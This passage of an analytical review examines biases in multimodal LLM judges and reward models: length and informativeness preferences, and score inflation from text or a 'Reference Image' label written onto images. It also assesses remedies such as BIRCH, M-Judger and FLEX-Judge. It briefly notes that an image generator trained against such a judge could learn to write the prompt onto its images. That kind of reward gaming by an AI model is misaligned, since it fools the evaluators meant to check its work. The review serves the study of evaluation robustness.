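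Writing the prompt on the image had a much stronger effect, which the scale's lower limit can't explain. It raised scores for every judge in every scene type. LLaVA-1.5-13B's average rose from 1.11 to 2.30 for indoor scenes and from 2.86 to 3.99 for outdoor scenes. GPT-4o's rose from 1.14 to 1.64 for indoor scenes and from 2.37 to 2.71 for outdoor scenes. The judges seem to treat the words as evidence of what the picture shows.

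Adding the words "Reference Image" to an image is the closest these studies come to testing a multimodal judge with a false claim of authority. It raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's scores by 7% to 37% in all five kinds of scene and slightly lowered GPT-4o's in all five. The scores of the other three judges in the detailed results didn't change in a consistent direction. Because the claim is in the image rather than in an answer, the result doesn't directly show how judges would score answers with invented citations.

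The effect of boxes is harder to interpret. They raised GPT-4o's average score for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05, which Hwang and colleagues count as unfair inflation. But a box may also help a judge detect an object it had missed. Human annotators gave the indoor images an average of 2.48, so if the two scales are comparable, the boxes brought GPT-4o's average closer to the human one. Comparing GPT-4o's scores for the boxed images with the human score for each image would show whether the boxes misled the judge or helped it, but the study doesn't report this comparison.

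The beauty filter did not consistently raise scores across judges. Four judges scored the filtered pictures 2.6% to 3.8% higher, and four scored them 0.5% to 8.3% lower. Hwang and colleagues stress the increases, three of which came from open models, and are concerned that judges may reinforce conventional standards of beauty. But the two largest changes were decreases, of 8.3% for GPT-4o and 4.2% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

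Altering an image can also change which of two images a judge prefers. For each prompt, Hwang and colleagues generated a second image in the same way as the first and had GPT-4.1-mini compare the two in both orders. For people, animals, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes, the first images won no more often than the second. After the researchers altered the first images, those images won more often. A developer who uses such a judge as a reward model could therefore train an image generator to write the prompt across its images.

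In all of these experiments, the image is the thing being judged. It can also be the evidence for judging an answer, and Lee and colleagues tested whether changes to its look then affect the score. They applied transformations that should preserve the meaning of the image and measured stability as

stability = 1 − |score before − score after| / largest possible change

on a scale from 1 to 10. Stability averaged 0.835 across their judges. For an answer that first received an 8, the largest possible change is 7 points, so 0.835 corresponds to a shift of about 1.2 points. The measure ignores direction and can't show whether judges favour answers to better-looking pictures.

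Some of this instability would occur even if the image stayed the same, because judges don't always repeat their scores. Lee and colleagues report the variance between runs. If this refers to repeated scores for the same answer, two runs should differ on average by about 1.13 times the square root of the variance. For Gemini 3 Pro, that is about 0.9 points. Its stability of 0.889 corresponds to a shift of 0.8 from a score of 8, so ordinary variation could account for the whole effect. For Claude Opus 4.5 in thinking mode, the expected difference is 0.5 and the shift is about 1.1, so changing the look of the image probably did affect its scores.

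## Reducing the bias without penalising useful detail

A remedy works if it raises a judge's accuracy on pairs where the shorter or less informative answer is right, without lowering it on pairs where the longer or more informative answer is right. A smaller gap between these two accuracies doesn't prove that the judge has improved, because a judge that picks answers at random has no length bias.

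Reducing the bias without penalising useful detail is harder than just removing the preference. In the simple model from the first section, lowering the bonus b raises accuracy on one group of MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs and lowers it on the other. With b at zero, GPT-4o would be right on about 58% of the pairs in each group, and its overall accuracy would drop by about eight percentage points. To raise accuracy on both groups, a remedy has to increase the quality margin d, which here also reflects how well the judge detects the difference in quality.

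### Telling the judge to ignore length

The simplest remedy is to warn the judge in the prompt against favouring longer answers, and many of the prompts in these studies already include such a warning. Even with it, GPT-4.1 on M-JudgeBench and the speech judges that Manakul and colleagues tested favoured longer answers. Zou and colleagues included a similar warning in the prompt for their remedy, but GPT-4o still had a length bias of 20.3 points.

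These results show that a large bias can remain despite the instruction, but not how much the instruction helps. Measuring that requires running the same judge on the same pairs with and without the instruction. The instruction could also make some judges overcorrect and favour short answers. Qwen3-VL-4B strongly favoured short reasoning under the M-JudgeBench prompt, but without that comparison it is unclear whether the instruction contributed.

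A judge that perfectly followed an instruction to ignore length could still prefer the answer with the invented park name, because it would be rewarding the name rather than the extra words. When Zou and colleagues padded the answers to equal length, most of the informativeness bias remained, which suggests that following the instruction would do little to reduce it.

A better instruction might be to reject any answer that contradicts the image and compare detail only among the rest. The M-JudgeBench prompt comes close, since it puts the correctness of the final answer above everything else. GPT-4.1 still chose the long wrong answer over the short correct one in two-thirds of pairs, and setting clear priorities does little to help if the judge doesn't notice which answer is wrong.

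### Giving the judge a reference

Zou and colleagues therefore tried adding the facts in the image to the comparison as text. They tested three kinds of reference, all written by the judge.

The simplest is a caption of the image. It changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction for all eight judges on both benchmarks. The judge writes the caption without seeing the candidate answers, so the caption often leaves out the fact in dispute. In the park example, it doesn't indicate whether a name is visible, and the judge again accepts the invented name.

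The judge can instead answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. This helps it catch the unsupported park name, because its own answer states that no sign shows the name. But the judge may then reject true details because its own answer left them out. In one example, the question asks for the make of a car, and both candidate answers correctly say Volkswagen. The one labelled as better also mentions a charging cable and infers that the car is electric or hybrid. Gemini 2.5 Flash's own answer gave only the make, so it dismissed the inference as speculation and chose the shorter answer.

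The third method, BIRCH, builds the reference from the candidates. In the paper's illustration, one candidate identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747, which the image doesn't establish. The method has three steps:

1. The judge checks each candidate against the image and corrects it. It replaces "Boeing 747" with "a commercial airliner" and notes that the image doesn't confirm the exact model.
2. The judge merges the corrected candidates into one reference, which keeps the supported details from both.
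3. The judge compares the original candidates with this reference. The claim about the 747 now conflicts with a written statement, while true details match the reference and can count in a candidate's favour.

The candidate answers determine what the judge checks, so the reference covers the claims on which they differ. In the Volkswagen example, the reference includes the charging cable, and Gemini chooses the more detailed answer.

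The table compares GPT-4o's results on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Accuracies are percentages, biases are percentage points, and the last two columns are the values that the simple model implies.

| Method | Chosen answer more informative | Chosen answer less informative | Overall | Informativeness bias | Length bias | d | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 85.3 | 26.3 | 66.5 | 59.0 | 32.9 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
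| Judge's own answer | 80.7 | 31.8 | 65.1 | 48.9 | 16.9 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| BIRCH | 90.1 | 45.3 | 75.8 | 44.8 | 20.3 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Using the judge's own answer does not meet the standard for success. It lowers GPT-4o's preference for informative answers without making the model better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so one accuracy rises while the other falls. The method would look successful if length bias were the only measure, since it reduces that bias more than BIRCH does.

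BIRCH raises both accuracies. Under the model, most of this benefit comes from a larger d, while b falls only modestly. The same holds for the four other judges with published results (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.2-90B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B and Phi-4-multimodal), whose implied d roughly doubles or triples while b falls by between 5% and 26%. BIRCH therefore seems to work mainly by helping judges find errors, even though Zou and colleagues designed it to reduce a bias. These estimates are only approximate because they assume that the average quality margin is the same in both groups of pairs.

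BIRCH improves the judges enough that five of the eight beat the rule of always choosing the more informative answer on MLLM-as-a-Judge, whereas none do without a reference.

### Where BIRCH fails

GPT-4o with BIRCH still chooses wrongly in more than half of the correctness-driven subset. Sometimes its reference repeats a candidate's error. One question asks how many likes a TikTok user received. The chart shows 5,200 million, but the wrong candidate answers 5.2 million and adds a description of the chart. GPT-4o copied the 5.2 million into its reference and then chose that candidate because the two matched.

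A good reference answer isn't always enough to prevent the bias either. In another case, the question asks what is inside a balloon that a boy is holding. Only the shorter candidate answers directly, but the judge preferred the more informative one even though it had an accurate reference.

The method also depends on the judge's visual ability. It raised Llama-3.2-90B's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge by 9.8 points, but LLaVA-1.6-34B's by only 2.6. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the correctness of the references, those from Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.38 and those from LLaVA-1.5-13B 3.74, compared with 3.10 and 3.21 for the original candidates. This supports the idea that better visual ability produces better references, but GPT-5 is itself a judge and may favour the references because they combine details from two answers.

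Zou and colleagues corrected some of the labels themselves, which creates some doubt about the size of the gains. In two of the four published corrections, involving the flags and the red car, they changed the label from a more specific or longer answer to a plainer one. BIRCH tends to move verdicts in the same direction. If they used the same idea of a good answer to correct the labels and to design BIRCH, the corrected labels may favour it. Results on the original labels, or only on pairs with unchanged labels, would settle this.

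BIRCH also takes about twice as long. With LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the time per pair rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds. The extra computation probably doesn't explain the improvement, because writing an answer first also requires another pass and made GPT-4o slightly less accurate. But correcting two answers takes more work than writing a short one. It would be useful to test a judge that lists the claims in both candidates and marks each as true or false, without writing a merged reference. If accuracy rose as much, the improvement would come from checking the claims rather than from the merged reference.

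### Training on ordinary preference data

Training could improve a judge without slowing down every comparison. The usual approach is to train the judge on many labelled pairs so that its choices match the labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-VL Reward*, trained a reward model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 190,000 such pairs. Its overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 48.0% to 73.1%.

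The gain was uneven. Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 80.0% on hallucination pairs but fell from 63.0% to 61.0% on reasoning pairs, the only ones with matched lengths. The tasks also differ, so this doesn't prove that the model learned a shortcut based on length. The training data included RLAIF-V, so the overlap with the benchmark mentioned earlier may have contributed. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite chosen answers that an earlier reward model had scored low or barely above the rejected ones. A model trained on these pairs could learn to recognise GPT-4o's style.

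Chen, Yao and colleagues tested more directly how ordinary preference data affects length bias. They combined ten public datasets into a set of about 142,000 pairs and removed questions that also appear in the benchmarks. They then trained six models on this set and tested them on M-JudgeBench, including its three length conditions. The table gives the results for LLaVA-v1.6 in percent. The last column shows the results with 13,000 specially built pairs added, which the next part describes.

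| Test | Before training | Ordinary data | Ordinary data plus special pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 39.9 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| M-JudgeBench, all length pairs | 40.9 | 23.2 | 46.0 |
| Short reasoning correct | 52.5 | 88.0 | 89.5 |
| Long reasoning correct | 45.5 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| Bare answer correct | 35.5 | 3.3 | 41.0 |

Training on ordinary data raised LLaVA's accuracy on VL-RewardBench by almost 33 points, but it also gave the model a strong preference for shorter reasoning. LLaVA chose the shorter reasoning in about 54% of the crossed pairs before this training and in 85% afterwards. A developer who looked only at the VL-RewardBench score would have seen the large gain in accuracy and missed the length bias.

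Part of that improvement may be an artefact of how VL-RewardBench selected its pairs. The selection depended on the failures of four models, including LLaVA-1.6-7B. The model tested here is the same one or a close relative, so its initial score was probably unusually low. But InternVL3.5-8B's score also rose, from 51.1% to 75.6%, even though that model had no part in the selection. Its accuracy when the long reasoning was correct, however, fell from 58.8% to 39.1%.

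All six models moved towards choosing shorter reasoning, and their accuracy on pairs with long correct reasoning fell by 20 to 34 points. After training, Qwen3-VL-4B chose the shorter reasoning in 96% of the crossed pairs, regardless of which was correct. Instructing such a judge to avoid long answers would be the wrong remedy.

The training data is a likely cause. In POVID, one of the ten datasets, the chosen answer is usually the shorter one. But POVID makes up only 6% of the training set, so much of the effect must come from elsewhere, perhaps from reasoning data in which wrong solutions tend to be longer.

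VL-RewardBench didn't reveal the problem, even though its chosen and rejected answers have similar lengths overall. A preference for short chains of thought may have little effect on judgements of the benchmark's many descriptions and brief answers. Alternatively, the models may have improved enough at detecting false claims to outweigh any loss from length bias. Splitting the results by whether the chosen or rejected answer is longer would help to distinguish these explanations.

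Developers can also control length in the training data. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) limited the ratio between the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers when training a reward model, then used that model to train a chat model. On WildVision, the chat model's average reply length rose from 274 to 283 tokens with the limit and to 361 without it. The paper adds that judges such as GPT-4 favour longer replies even when the extra detail is unnecessary, and that it kept the limit for the sake of users, not benchmark scores. The lengths alone don't show whether the shorter replies lost useful detail. That would require checking what the extra 78 tokens contained.

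### Pairs that cross length and correctness

The 13,000 pairs come from Judge-MCTS, a method that Chen, Yao and colleagues developed to produce right and wrong reasoning of different lengths. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones.

Judge-MCTS builds a tree that starts with a question and an image, and each branch adds a step of reasoning, such as identifying an object or applying a formula. Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes the steps, and the search estimates how likely each partial solution is to reach the correct answer. A second model, Seed1.6-VL, guides the selection. Judge-MCTS keeps paths that go wrong as well as the best path, unlike most uses of tree search, and this gives four kinds of solution to the same question.

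Suppose, for example, that a diagram shows a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 4. A short correct solution multiplies the two, halves the result and gets 12. A long correct one first explains which line is the height. A short wrong solution forgets to halve and gets 24, and a long wrong one describes the diagram carefully but misreads the height as 5 and gets 15. The method then builds four types of training pair:

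| Chosen | Rejected | What the judge can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Short correct | Short wrong | To find the error without help from length |
| Long correct | Long wrong | To find the error in longer reasoning |
| Short correct | Long wrong | Not to favour the longer answer |
| Long correct | Short wrong | Not to favour the shorter answer |

If the last two types are equally common, choosing by length is right only half the time, so training does not reward the judge for relying on length.

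For LLaVA, this didn't work as intended. The special pairs raised its score on all length pairs from 23.2% to 46.0%, but nearly all of the gain came from bare answers. Its accuracy when the long reasoning was correct stayed at about 17%, so the judge was as strongly biased towards shorter reasoning as before. The special pairs made up only about 8% of the training data, which may have been too little to offset the rest.

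Chen, Yao and colleagues also used the special pairs in reinforcement learning, rewarding the judge for choosing correctly and using the required format. They started with models already trained on the ordinary data and trained them further on a mixture in which almost half of the pairs were special. They call the resulting judges M-Judger. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B in percent.

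| Test | Before training | Ordinary data | Special pairs added | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning correct | 65.2 | 90.2 | 83.7 | 73.2 |
| Long reasoning correct | 52.0 | 26.8 | 40.6 | 51.4 |
| Bare answer correct | 2.7 | 4.3 | 15.3 | 35.6 |
| Similar lengths | 63.6 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| VL-RewardBench | 63.9 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 80.8 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 65.7 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 65.5 |

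Reinforcement learning nearly meets the standard for success. Compared with the untrained model, accuracy rises by eight points where the short reasoning is correct and falls by less than one point where the long reasoning is correct. Each figure covers 325 pairs, so the small fall could easily be chance. The judge favours short reasoning by 22 points, up from 13 before training. Most of the change in the crossed pairs therefore reverses the harm from ordinary data.

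The paper gives the final score on all length pairs as 44.5%, although the three conditions in the table imply 46.4%. On either figure, nearly all of the improvement over the untrained model comes from bare answers. That gain is hard to interpret because M-JudgeBench never pairs a bare wrong answer with correct reasoning. The judge may have learned to recognise more correct answers, or it may just have become more willing to accept an answer without an explanation. This greater willingness probably accounts for much of the gain, since accuracy rose by 33 points on bare answers but by only four on pairs of similar length.

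Chen, Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes better use of a small amount of good data than supervised training, which teaches the judge to reproduce the correct verdict. Their comparison doesn't isolate the learning method, because the reinforcement-learning model also received three passes of extra training beyond the ordinary data, and almost half of the extra data consisted of special pairs. Supervised training on the same mixture, after the same first stage, would show how much the method matters.

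### Training on text alone

FLEX-Judge, by Ko and colleagues, uses no images in training. The researchers had a text judge compare or score answers with written reasoning, and discarded its judgements when its scores disagreed with GPT-4o's. They chose 1,000 judgements with long reasoning from the roughly 20,000 that remained, on the theory that difficult cases need more explanation. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these for about an hour and a half on two graphics cards.

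Ko and colleagues trained a model to examine answers step by step in text, hoping it would do the same with images. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 36.3% to 48.6%. When they trained the model to give its verdict before its reasoning, accuracy reached only 39.3%, so writing the reasoning first seems to account for most of the gain. Training on more text improved the model's judgements of text but worsened its judgements of images, which the researchers attribute to the model losing some of its ability to process images.

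The size of FLEX-Judge's gain depends heavily on the baseline score. Wang and colleagues measured 48.0% on VL-RewardBench for the same untrained model, almost equal to FLEX-Judge's score after training. The two groups may have used different prompts or versions of the benchmark, which its creators revised shortly after Ko and colleagues finished their experiments. Part of the gain may come from an ability that the original model already had and that a different prompt could bring out.

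Better reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce length bias. In *Judging the Judges*, a prompt that required step-by-step analysis increased GPT-4o's preference for longer answers. FLEX-Judge is prompted to avoid bias from length and style, but its overall accuracy doesn't show whether it succeeds. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs without ties, it scored 65.5%, slightly less than a rule that always picks the more informative answer would score on the corrected labels. FLEX-Judge could have reached that score by checking the image or by favouring detail.

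### Whether the gains carry over to other tests

BIRCH improved all eight judges on both MLLM-as-a-Judge and VL-RewardBench, which is encouraging, although the gains were usually smaller on VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o, for example, gained 9.3 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 5.8 on VL-RewardBench. But neither benchmark is a fully independent test, because Zou and colleagues had identified the bias on both and corrected their labels. The gains may therefore come partly from BIRCH suiting these benchmarks rather than fixing the underlying problem.

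The evidence for M-Judger is weaker. Its special training pairs have the same structure as the crossed pairs in M-JudgeBench, and Seed1.6-VL, which guided the search for them, also wrote some of the benchmark's long answers. On Multimodal RewardBench, which has a different structure, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 65.7% before any training and 65.5% after reinforcement learning. Chen, Yao and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results on all three benchmarks, but in their own table an earlier reward model, R1-Reward, scores 80.1% on Multimodal RewardBench. The score on VL-RewardBench rose by 17 points, but training on ordinary data had already produced 13 of them.

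The M-Judger evaluation also left out Multimodal RewardBench's safety questions because the right reply was always "unclear". Those questions test whether a judge accepts a reply that honestly admits to not knowing, so the results don't show whether M-Judger would choose correctly in a case like the park name example.

A fairer test would swap the benchmarks, with BIRCH judging the crossed pairs of M-JudgeBench and M-Judger judging the correctness-driven subset of MLLM-as-a-Judge. BIRCH might do poorly on mathematics problems that the judge can't solve, because it could copy the wrong result into its reference, as it did with the TikTok figure. M-Judger's remaining preference for short reasoning could raise its score on the correctness-driven subset, where the better answer is often the shorter one. That gain would be a real improvement only if M-Judger did no worse on pairs where the more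 informative answer is right.
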